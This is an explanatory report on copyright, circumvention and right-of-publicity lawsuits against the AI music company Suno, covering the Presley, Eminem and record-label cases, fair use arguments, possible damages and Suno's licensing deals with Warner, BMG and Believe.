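# The Elvis Presley and Eminem Lawsuits Against Suno and the Company's Wider Legal Battles

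## What Suno does and who owns the rights in a song

On 6 November 2026, the companies that control Elvis Presley's music, name and image sued the AI music company Suno in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). Eight Mile Style, a publisher of Eminem's songs, filed a separate suit against Suno in California the same day. The plaintiffs are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

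Record labels had by then been suing Suno over recordings for more than two years. The November plaintiffs rely mainly on rights in songs as written and, in Presley's case, in his voice. One famous track can involve all of these rights, each with a different owner, and permission from one owner does not bind the others.

### How Suno makes a track

Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, turns written descriptions into finished songs. Its founders had worked together at Kensho Technologies, an AI firm, and launched a test version in July 2023. A user types a prompt, such as a request for a jazz song about New York, and can add lyrics. Within seconds, the service returns two audio files. Since November 2024, users have also been able to upload audio and get back a new interpretation of it. Paying subscribers may use their tracks commercially, for instance on Spotify. This account comes from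 UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by Universal and Sony against Suno, but the dispute is not about these basic features.

The dispute concerns three acts: obtaining audio, training a model on it, and producing outputs. Each can bring liability without the others.

Suno first has to obtain audio for training. It has admitted taking training audio from YouTube with the downloading tool YT-DLP but denies that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). YouTube offers most users this audio only for streaming. It encrypts the address of each media file with a "rolling cipher", an algorithm that changes periodically, so that outside programs cannot simply fetch the file. Saving a permanent copy anyway is called stream-ripping.

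Under 17 U.S.C. 1201, nobody may circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, regardless of what they later do with the work. Udio, a rival music generator, asked the court to dismiss Sony's claim under this section, arguing that YouTube's system controls copying rather than access. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claim proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). He decided only that Sony's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. Plaintiffs can add a rights-information claim under 17 U.S.C. 1202 if the copier removed or altered data that identify a work's author, owner or terms of use.

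Training involves repeated copying. According to the labels, Suno cleans the files it has collected, converts them to standard formats, makes further copies in an encoding that a model can process, and feeds these to the model. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it can produce audio with the patterns of its examples. Suno describes the same process as showing a program millions of recordings to derive statistical insights. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so UMG Recordings and its co-plaintiffs argue that Suno infringed as soon as it copied their recordings to build its models, even if no output ever resembled one of them.

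Suno changed its training data for v6, the family of models it launched on 9 September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed data and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). According to Suno, the user data record which of two versions of a song a user preferred and do not include uploaded audio. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony argue Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Suno planned to retire its older models on the day of the launch, though this would not undo the copying done to train them.

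Outputs raise different questions because they may repeat a protected melody or lyric, or sound like a particular singer. This kind of model computes a new audio file from its parameters instead of playing back a stored track. But a model that has adapted too closely to its training examples, a fault called overfitting, can reproduce parts of them.

Suno told Henderson that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that outside providers help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics. Blocking names alone cannot rule out imitation. The labels say that the prompt "70s pop" once produced vocals that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell from the band's. That test predates v6, so it is evidence of what the older models could do but only weak evidence about the current ones.

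### Composition, recording and voice

A composition is a song as written, including its melody, harmony and lyrics. Its federal copyright usually belongs to the songwriters or to a publisher, a company that owns or administers songs and collects the money they earn. A sound recording is one particular recorded performance of that song. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits* (Moreno, 2025) explained that the recording has a separate federal copyright, which a record label usually owns. A songwriter can therefore earn money from recordings of a song without owning them.

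The right of publicity comes from state law and does not depend on authorship. It lets a person control commercial use of their name, image and likeness and, in many states, their voice. The person normally holds the right, though some states let it pass to heirs or companies after death. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 bars unauthorised commercial use of a cloned voice, and it is not limited to software. Complete Music Update's *Johnny Cash estate uses ELVIS Act to sue Coke* reported that Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the act over an advertisement sung by a tribute act.

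The table applies these rules to one song by each artist.

| Right | "Lose Yourself" (Eminem, 2002) | "Can't Help Falling in Love" (Presley, 1961) |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated | Claimed by Presley rights companies under Authentic Brands Group |
| Sound recording | Probably Universal, whose label Interscope released it | Probably Sony, which now owns RCA, the label that released it |
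| Voice | Eminem, unless he has assigned the right | Claimed by Elvis Presley Enterprises |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated control rights in hundreds of Eminem compositions, according to *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written with ChatGPT. A court judgment also supports their claim to "Lose Yourself". In 2017 the New Zealand High Court found that the country's National Party had infringed the two companies' copyright in the song by using a sound-alike in an election advertisement.

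Kreps (2026) reported in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission* that Presley's rights holders sued Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, in October 2026 over 274 songs they say they own, including "Can't Help Falling in Love." Presley sang that song, but Hugo Peretti, Luigi Creatore and George David Weiss wrote it. According to Kreps, the licensing company Authentic Brands Group controls both Presley's music and his likeness, which is why one group of plaintiffs can sue over songs and voice together. A publisher of Eminem's songs is in a weaker position because owning a composition gives it no right in the rapper's voice.

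The owners listed for recordings are inferred from the labels that released the tracks. Release is good evidence of ownership, but a contract can let the artist keep ownership or regain it later.

The rights in a recording also depend on its age. University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings* explains that federal copyright did not cover recordings made before 15 February 1972 until the Music Modernization Act of 2018, so nearly all of Presley's best-known recordings depend on that act for federal protection. Their owner can claim statutory damages only after filing details of each recording with the US Copyright Office, which then lists it in a public index. Eminem's recordings fall under the ordinary rules.

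### Why a sound-alike does not infringe a recording

Congress made the copyright in a recording narrower than the copyright in a composition. Section 114 of the U.S. Code's copyright title, *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, sets out the limits. The argument that matters for Suno is based on subsection (b) and has four steps.

1. The owner of any copyright normally controls copies of the work and new works derived from it.
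2. For a recording, the right over copies reaches only those that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording".
3. The right over derivative works reaches only those in which someone has rearranged, remixed or otherwise altered the actual sounds.
4. Neither right extends to another recording that consists "entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original.

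A band that records its own note-for-note version of a hit has therefore not infringed the original recording. According to the legislative note that Counsel Stack reprints, the committee that drafted the provision meant this to hold even for a performer who tries to imitate another's performance as exactly as possible. Taylor Swift relied on the same rule when she re-recorded albums whose original recordings someone else owned.

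Suppose Suno's service produced a track with the melody and words of "Can't Help Falling in Love", sung in a voice very like Presley's. The owner of the composition could object to the melody and words, and the holder of Presley's publicity right could object to the voice, if the applicable state law covers it. Sony, assuming it owns the 1961 recording, would have no claim over the output unless the track contained actual sounds from that recording. If the same voice sang a new melody with new words, only the publicity claim would remain. If an ordinary voice sang the original song, only the composition claim would remain.

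The labels pleaded their case with this limit in mind. UMG Recordings and its co-plaintiffs do not currently allege that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings, unless discovery shows that the outputs recapture portions of them. They use the resemblances as evidence of what Suno copied for training, and one of their main examples is Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Universal owns Berry's recording, but Suno replied that the composition belongs to BMG Rights Management and Music Services, neither of which is a plaintiff, as Moreno reported. A melody that reappears in an output may help Universal prove copying, but any claim over the melody itself belongs to the composition's owners.

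Section 114(b) does not excuse the training copies, because a file downloaded from YouTube contains the actual sounds. It may not protect every output either. Congress wrote the rule with human imitators in mind, and a court could question whether a track is an "independent" fixation when the model that made it learned from copies of the original. The track must also consist "entirely" of other sounds. The labels cite an output that opens with the "CashMoneyAP" tag, a producer's short audio signature. The exemption could still apply if the model synthesised a close imitation of the tag, but not if it reproduced even that snippet from a recording. Listening alone may not reveal which happened.

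Suno also has an argument based on the law of cover versions. A compulsory licence lets anyone record a cover of a published song without the owner's consent, provided the cover keeps the song's basic melody and character. Suno and Udio have argued that outputs resembling existing recordings are lawful in themselves, and Eric Lane, a lawyer interviewed by Moreno, wondered whether such an output might count as a cover. The comparison helps Suno more against a label than against a publisher, because a company can rely on a compulsory licence only if it meets the conditions, which include paying royalties to the owner of the composition.

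### Fair use and the price of losing

Suno's main defence to the claims over training is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Under 17 U.S.C. 107 a court weighs four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Commercial copying that serves the same purpose as the original is harder to justify than copying for a new purpose.
- **Nature of the work.** Creative works such as songs get stronger protection than factual ones.
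- **Amount taken.** The court considers how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that portion was.
- **Effect on the market.** The court asks whether the use harms the value of the work or the actual and potential markets for it, including the market for licences.

Suno argues that any copying took place in a back-end process, invisible to the public, and served to make a new product. The labels answer that the new product is more music, sold to the same listeners. They also argue that large numbers of machine-made tracks will harm the market for human recordings even if no track copies one of them, a theory known as market dilution.

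Lawyers disagree about how plausible that harm is. William Frankel of Crowell & Moring told Moreno in 2025 that the competition argument seemed "a bit farfetched", since people will still want the Doors or the Beatles. Avery Williams of McKool Smith thought the labels had a strong case on market harm and noted that streaming platforms already carried many AI-generated songs. Frankel's point applies better to famous acts than to anonymous background music, whose listeners may not care who performs it.

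The labels contend that fair use is no defence to circumvention. Fair use is also a copyright doctrine, so it does not directly apply to a right-of-publicity claim under state law.

A plaintiff who seeks statutory damages does not have to prove actual loss. The maximum for wilful copyright infringement is $150,000 per work, and a defendant who made many copies of one work owes only one award. Damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and $2,500 to $25,000 for each rights-information violation.

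In the October suit against Anthropic, for example, copyright damages for 274 songs could reach at most $41.1 million. One act of circumvention per song would add up to $685,000, and one rights-information violation per song would add up to $6.85 million. These federal ranges do not apply to the right of publicity, where the remedy depends on state law.

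## Universal, Sony and Warner against Suno over recordings

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno in the federal court for Massachusetts on 24 June 2024, in case No. 1:24-cv-11611. They filed a parallel suit against Udio in New York. In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), the labels named 560 recordings as an illustrative sample of what they said Suno had copied. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and left the case. Universal and Sony continued it, and in September 2026 they filed another suit over 60,202 more recordings. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV is hearing both cases.

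### Inferring the training data from outputs

When the labels sued, they did not know which recordings Suno had trained on, because Suno had told them its training data was confidential. They looked for traces of their recordings in its outputs. Their testers wrote prompts describing the decade, genre and singer of a well-known record, and pasted in the original lyrics. The prompts contained only text, so any resemblance in melody or rhythm had to come from the model. The table shows four of the examples that UMG Recordings and its co-plaintiffs reported.

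| Recording | Prompt, entered with the original lyrics | Similar outputs | One of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Berry, "Johnny B. Goode" | 1950s rock and roll, 12-bar blues and an energetic male singer-guitarist | 29 | Rhythm of the chorus and melodic shape of "go Johnny, go, go" |
| Bill Haley & His Comets, "Rock Around the Clock" | "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" | 10 | Nearly the same melody on the title line |
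| Jerry Lee Lewis, "Great Balls of Fire" | "1950s rock and roll, jerry lee lewis, sun studio" | 10 | The large vocal leap up to the word "great" |
| B.B. King, "The Thrill is Gone" | Slow minor blues from 1969 with electric guitar and a gritty voice | 6 | Identical pitches on the title phrase |

The labels counted the outputs that resembled a song but not the attempts that failed, and they claimed only that the test "sometimes reveals" what Suno copied. They also scored matches generously, moving each original into the key of the output and treating a note as the same pitch even if it had changed from major to minor. Some of the matches are still too long to be chance. In the first two lines of one "Johnny B. Goode" output, the melody differed from Berry's only in the change from major to minor and two small rhythmic details.

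The labels did not allege that these outputs were infringing, since section 114(b) permits sound-alikes. They avoided a claim they would probably have lost, but their choice also allowed Suno to make what is now its main defence, that its training copies were a hidden step towards products the labels themselves do not call unlawful.

### Suno's first answer

In its response on 1 August 2024, Suno (2024) admitted that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some that the plaintiffs owned. Suno described the training data as essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The main dispute therefore became whether Suno had been entitled to copy the labels' music.

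Suno still disputed the prompt test. It pointed out that Spotify carries hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" and that a model could have learned the rhythm of the chorus from any of them. It also argued that the features the labels had found were largely features of the composition, which belongs to two music publishers. Suno added that the labels' lawyers had broken its terms of service, and had apparently infringed the publishers' rights, by entering the lyrics. It said it had designed the tool not to process requests that name an artist, although at least two of the labels' prompts named one.

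Suno was right that no one can tell from a familiar melody which recording a model learned from. But this does little to defend the training itself, since the labels need only show that Suno copied recordings they own. It also does not help Suno against the owner of a composition, such as Eight Mile Style, which holds the kind of right that Suno said the labels lacked.

Suno argued in its fair-use defence that US courts had always allowed "intermediate" copying, done behind the scenes to make a non-infringing product. Its examples included Google's searchable index of library books and a plagiarism detector that stored student papers. Neither competed with the works copied, so Suno also relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a games company had copied Sega's code to make rival games for Sega's console. The labels rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme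 Court said that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original is likely to weigh against fair use.

*Sega* helps Suno because Accolade, the copier in that case, competed directly with Sega and still won. However, Accolade copied the code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console, and copyright does not protect such functional requirements. Suno says genres and styles are equally free for anyone to use. The labels reply that Suno copied the recordings for their expressive qualities.

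Suno also pleaded copyright misuse, a defence that lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner uses it to gain control beyond what the law grants. Suno alleged that the plaintiffs probably control well over 75 per cent of the recordings that US consumers tend to hear, and that they use contract terms to stop streaming services from favouring smaller, cheaper labels. It compared their suit with musicians' campaigns against records in the 1930s and synthesisers in the 1960s. Even if Suno proves its allegations, it will have to connect the conduct to the copyrights in the case, because suing someone for copying a recording is an ordinary use of copyright.

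### Fingerprints in the training data

The labels no longer rely on resemblances between songs as evidence. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that Suno told them in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. To find out which recordings Suno had taken, the labels used Audible Magic, which reduces a recording to a digital fingerprint and searches a database for a match.

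The fingerprinting was slow, according to the labels' filing, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*. Suno agreed to it in June 2025 but withdrew its consent in July. Magistrate judge Paul Levenson was sceptical of Suno's security concerns and suggested a compromise, which the parties finalised in October. The labels' experts then spent two weeks in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers, fingerprinting every audio file. The labels received Audible Magic's results on 15 January 2026.

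The labels said Suno had trained on "millions" of their recordings. They chose 61,026 of these to add to the suit after checking by hand which ones they could show they owned and had registered.

This evidence largely answers Suno's objection about "Johnny B. Goode". A fingerprint comes from the sound of a particular recording, so it can distinguish Berry's record from a cover with the same melody. However, the count comes from the labels, and Suno has not accepted that the labels own the listed recordings.

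### Does YouTube's rolling cipher control access?

In September 2025, the labels asked to add a circumvention claim under section 1201(a). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, which showed that AI companies could face large payouts over how they obtained training data.

The claim depends on what YouTube's rolling cipher does. Every video has two web addresses. A viewer sees the page address but not the file address, which leads to the media file that plays inside the page. The cipher encrypts only the file address, but YouTube's player can still find and play the file. YT-DLP also obtains the file, but how it does so is in dispute.

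Suno says that the cipher controls copying rather than access. Section 1201 bans circumventing a measure only if it controls access. If a measure protects only a right such as copying, section 1201(b) bans supplying tools to defeat it, but not defeating it. If Suno is right, its downloads did not violate section 1201, though they could still infringe copyright.

Suno argued that anyone can watch YouTube videos for free, so a person who saves one already had access to it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025) reported Suno's view that the labels are confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them. The labels answer that streaming a song through YouTube's player does not give the listener access to the underlying file, and that the cipher exists to keep outside programs away from it. They cite *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov*, a Virginia case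 against the operator of stream-ripping websites. The case ended in a default judgment, so the court did not hear the full defence that Suno is now making.

Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires a person to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court applied the section to the encryption on DVDs, although anyone who bought a disc could watch the film. The labels can argue from that decision that permission to play a work in an approved player does not necessarily include permission to open it elsewhere. But a DVD player needed a licensed key, whereas YouTube gives its player to anyone with a browser. If YT-DLP only repeats the steps that a browser takes, Suno has a fair argument that it did not bypass an access control.

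Saylor saw the same gap in the evidence when he allowed the labels to add the claim on 18 August 2026. He wrote that a final decision would need "a developed factual record" about the cipher and the tools, which might reach the files by authorised means or might bypass YouTube's measure altogether. Two days later he used the same reasoning to let a similar claim proceed in a suit by the country musician Tony Justice, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). Hellerstein, the judge in the Udio case, also wants more facts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Neither judge has decided whether the cipher is an access control.

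Suno (2026) answered the amended complaint on 1 September. It admitted using YT-DLP to obtain training audio from YouTube, but said it did not know what YouTube had intended in designing its technology. It also challenged the labels' standing, or right to bring the claim. Only a person "injured by a violation" can sue for circumvention, and Suno says the labels were not injured, as Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026) reported. The outlet understood Suno to mean that any lock belonged to YouTube.

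The labels upload recordings to artists' official YouTube channels themselves, and they reasonably reply that defeating the cipher allowed Suno to copy those recordings on such a scale. They say this injured them by taking away control over their own works, regardless of who built the cipher.

### A second suit and a $9 billion ceiling

In another order on 18 August, Saylor refused to let the labels add the 61,026 recordings to the 2024 suit. He accepted that they could pursue valid claims, but thought that so many new works would complicate and delay the case when fact discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, was almost over. He wrote that a ruling on fair use would probably settle the main issue, and that Suno was entitled to one without a long wait. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reported that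 Hellerstein had already refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in the Udio case.

Saylor expected that the labels might file a separate suit, which would probably come to him, and he considered two parallel cases the lesser of two unappealing options, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026). The labels filed their amended complaint on 25 August with the circumvention claim but without the extra recordings. On 18 September they filed the new suit, No. 1:26-cv-14275, covering 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add to the first.

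Universal's UMG Recordings and Capitol Records, Sony Music Entertainment and nine Sony affiliates filed the new suit, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They are suing for infringement of recordings made since 15 February 1972, infringement of older recordings, and circumvention. They also make the allegation about v6, which Suno denies, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

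The older recordings need a separate count because their federal protection comes from section 1401, part of the Music Modernization Act, rather than from ordinary copyright. The labels had divided their claims the same way in 2024. Suno can plead fair use against both sets of claims because section 1401 also allows that defence for older recordings.

The larger list raises the maximum damages for wilful infringement, at $150,000 per work, from $84 million for 560 recordings to about $9.03 billion for 60,202. The table adds the maximum for circumvention, assuming one act per recording.

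| Suit | Recordings | Copyright, at $150,000 each | Circumvention, at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 560 | $84 million | $1.4 million |
| September 2026 | 60,202 | $9.03 billion | $150.5 million |

Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, well below the maximum damages in the new suit alone. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) interpreted the longer list of recordings as a way to push Suno towards a settlement and a licence on the majors' terms. The figure for the 2024 suit may be slightly too high, because the original list included Warner's recordings.

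These sums are maximums, and an actual award could be far lower. If Suno infringed but not wilfully, the ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work, or about $45 million to $1.8 billion for 60,202 recordings.

Whether the infringement was wilful therefore depends largely on what Suno believed when it made the copies. The labels point to Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, who told *Rolling Stone* that lawsuits from music labels were "the risk we had to underwrite". He added that he probably would not have invested if Suno had already had deals with labels. His remarks show that at least one backer expected a legal fight, but not that Suno knew it would lose one. A company that reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a good defence against a claim of wilfulness.

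### Fair use in other AI cases

Suno relies on two California rulings from June 2025 about training language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. According to Music Business Worldwide, he called the use "spectacularly" transformative because the model's output did not resemble the books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but he disagreed with Alsup about market dilution, the argument that matters most to the labels.

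Alsup rejected the argument. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a model can produce far more competing works than any group of pupils could. He thought market dilution could often defeat a fair-use defence, even if no output copied a book. Meta won because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence that dilution was affecting them.

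A Delaware ruling is more favourable to the labels. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial material. Suno's 2024 claim that no court had ever ruled against intermediate copying is therefore out of date. However, Bibas stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, and Ross appealed.

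The labels can distinguish their case from the book cases because Anthropic copied books to build a general assistant, while Suno copied music to build a machine that makes music. But like the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the labels have not claimed that the model's outputs infringe, and Alsup gave the absence of that claim considerable weight. The labels will probably lose on training if Saylor reasons as Alsup did, but if he follows Chhabria, the result will depend on their evidence of harm.

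The labels describe two main kinds of harm. An advertiser or film-maker who would once have paid for a recording can now generate a similar track for almost nothing, and AI tracks take a share of streaming royalties. Services commonly divide a pool of money by each track's share of plays, so every play of an AI track leaves a little less for everyone else.

To show how much AI music is being released, the labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. But royalties depend on how often tracks are streamed. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer put AI tracks at only 1 to 3 per cent of streams and said that up to 85 per cent of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks took 2 per cent of a fixed royalty pool, everyone else's income from it would fall by 2 per cent. That is a lot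 of money across the whole industry, but far less than the upload figure suggests. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their share of streams could be higher on services that do not.

The labels must also connect the harm to Suno's copying of their recordings, rather than to AI music in general. The v6 model complicates the case for both sides. In an interview for Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, attributed much of the improvement in its models to research rather than training data. If a model trained without Universal's and Sony's music is just as good, Suno can argue that AI music would have flooded the market anyway. But the labels can ask why Suno needed to copy their recordings without permission.

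Lost licence fees are another contested form of harm. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees that authors might have charged for training. The reasoning would be circular, since any unlicensed use costs the owner a fee if one assumes the owner was entitled to charge for it. Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. The labels have more evidence of such a market than the authors did, because Suno and Udio have both signed licences with music companies. But in April 2026 Levenson refused the labels' request for documents about Suno's plans after the Warner deal, agreeing with Suno that settlements reveal little about a market. The labels had objected that the deal was a forward-looking commercial arrangement.

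Stream-ripping could affect Suno's fair use defence as well as the circumvention claim. Alsup found Anthropic's training fair but treated its permanent library of pirated books as a separate infringement. Complete Music Update read that ruling more broadly than Alsup wrote it, to mean that the defence fails if a company starts from pirated copies. Chhabria considered Meta's use of pirate libraries relevant but not decisive.

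Suno's position also differs from Anthropic's because pirate libraries distribute books without permission, whereas the labels had put at least some of these recordings on YouTube themselves. Suno may have saved the recordings unlawfully, but the copies it started from were not necessarily unlawful. The strength of the labels' piracy argument therefore depends on their case on the rolling cipher.

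None of these rulings binds Saylor, because they all come from courts in other federal circuits. *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, is a closer comparison. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) reports that the court there had scheduled a summary judgment hearing for 10 June 2026. A decision in that case would not bind Saylor either, and lyrics are only part of what a music generator learns.

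### The request for a stay and the timetable

Suno answered the new suit on 20 October 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), the company repeated its admission about YouTube and its defences of fair use and copyright misuse. It also pleaded innocent infringement and invalid registrations, and argued that the labels had sued too late over some of the copying.

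Ten days later Suno asked Saylor to stay the new suit until he decides summary judgment in the 2024 case. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) summarised Suno's argument that the two cases involve the same conduct and defences. Suno also argues that a ruling in the older case may settle whether the training was fair use, whether market dilution counts and whether section 1201(a) covers the rolling cipher. Saylor had written in August that he could pause a parallel case for this purpose. Suno says it is preserving the relevant data in the meantime.

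A stay would suit Suno because it would pause the $9 billion claim while the company defends against the $84 million one. The labels are not in a strong position to object, because when they tried to add the recordings to the 2024 case, they proposed that Saylor decide fair use before the parties examined who owned the new works. Saylor does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

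On the day Suno filed it, he changed the timetable of the 2024 case again. Fact discovery on the circumvention claim was to end on 20 November 2026, and the first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial. The December 2025 schedule had set that deadline at 14 August 2026, and it later moved to 8 January 2027 and then 9 April 2027.

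Each side will need time to answer the other's motions, so a ruling on fair use is unlikely before the autumn of 2027. Saylor can grant summary judgment only if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. If their experts disagree about how YT-DLP gets past the cipher, or about how much income AI music has cost the labels, he may have to leave those questions to a jury.

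## The Warner, BMG and Believe licences and whom they left out

While Suno was fighting Universal and Sony in court, it signed agreements with Warner Music Group in November 2025, the German-owned company BMG on 12 August 2026 and the French company Believe on 8 September 2026. The contracts are confidential. The companies have promised artists choice and payment, but have been less clear about who agreed to training and who gave up claims over Suno's past conduct.

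| | Warner | BMG | Believe and TuneCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Covered | Covered | Covered for artists who take part |
| Compositions | Opt-in for use in new songs; training not mentioned | Covered | Not stated |
| Past use | Ends the 2024 lawsuit, which concerned recordings | Settled for recordings and compositions | Not stated |
| Artists' choice | Opt-in for name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new songs | Opt-in, which may extend to training | Opt-in |
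| Money | Revenue share, amount undisclosed | Revenue share, amount undisclosed | Revenue share, amount undisclosed |

### What each company agreed

Warner and Suno announced that their deal settled the litigation between them in a joint press release, reproduced in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*. Warner's companies left the case in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. The suit concerned only recordings, so the announcement does not show that Warner also gave up claims over songs owned by its publishing arm, Warner Chappell.

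Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said artists and songwriters would have to opt in before new AI songs could use their names, images, likenesses, voices or compositions, according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*. Suno gave its users almost the same list, according to LexisNexis. Neither list includes recordings or training. An artist can apparently refuse to let Suno build a product around their voice, but neither company has said artists can keep their recordings out of the training data.

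Suno also bought the live-music service Songkick in the deal, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised it. Rolling Stone India reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the price was divided among ending the lawsuit, the music and Songkick.

BMG made the broadest announcement. Its deal covers both recordings and compositions and settles past use of both, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. BMG represents more than 3 million songs and recordings, including work by Tina Turner and Paul Simon. BMG promised protection and pay to artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG* (2026), by Suno's co-founder and chief executive Mikey Shulman, also mentions opportunities for those who opt in.

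In *Suno x BMG*, Schmahl interprets the opt-in as covering training, which would mean Suno may use music only from artists who have agreed. BMG's wording could also mean that artists choose only whether to appear in new products. BMG did not make its settlement of past use conditional on artists opting in. So even if an artist refuses to take part, BMG may already have settled any claim over earlier training, at least for rights that BMG owns.

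Believe distributes music for independent artists and labels, and runs TuneCore, a service for musicians who release their own work. In April 2026 TuneCore had said it would not release songs made with Suno. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, said tracks from the new models would become eligible for distribution through both services. Believe promised that participating artists would be paid, and said they would keep their rights as authors and in recordings, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Believe geht KI-Deal mit Suno ein*.

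Shulman did not mention any settlement with Believe's artists over past use of their music. Independent musicians often own their recordings, and a distributor cannot give up its clients' claims without their permission. A TuneCore artist may therefore still be free to sue over the older models, even after agreeing to take part in the new ones.

Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, confirmed that the agreements include revenue sharing with rights holders but would not give the terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the partner labels receive a share of Suno's revenue from the first day and decide how to divide it among their artists. That article dates the Believe deal to September 2025, a year too early, so its account of the payments needs corroboration.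 Constantin (2026) provided some in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, writing that the labels would be paid from the launch, and artists only when a planned product arrived.

Shulman calls that product "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. Ali Gatie, a singer-songwriter, is already testing the idea by letting fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. He told Axios that it could benefit artists if someone found a way to make money from it.

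### What changed with v6

Suno had promised Warner that it would launch licensed models and retire the existing ones, according to Constantin. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reported that Suno announced on 10 August 2026 that it would withdraw all its earlier models. It launched three new ones on 9 September. Subscribers, who pay $8 or $24 a month, can use v6 and the less predictable v6-wild. Anyone can use v6-mini, a faster version, for free.

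Brody told Axios that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and had also used technical lessons and listeners' preferences from its earlier models. Suno was only then adding music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists. It may therefore have trained the launch version of v6 on little or no music from BMG and Believe, although it named both companies as partners in developing the model. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), Brody referred less specifically to data licensed from "these partners".

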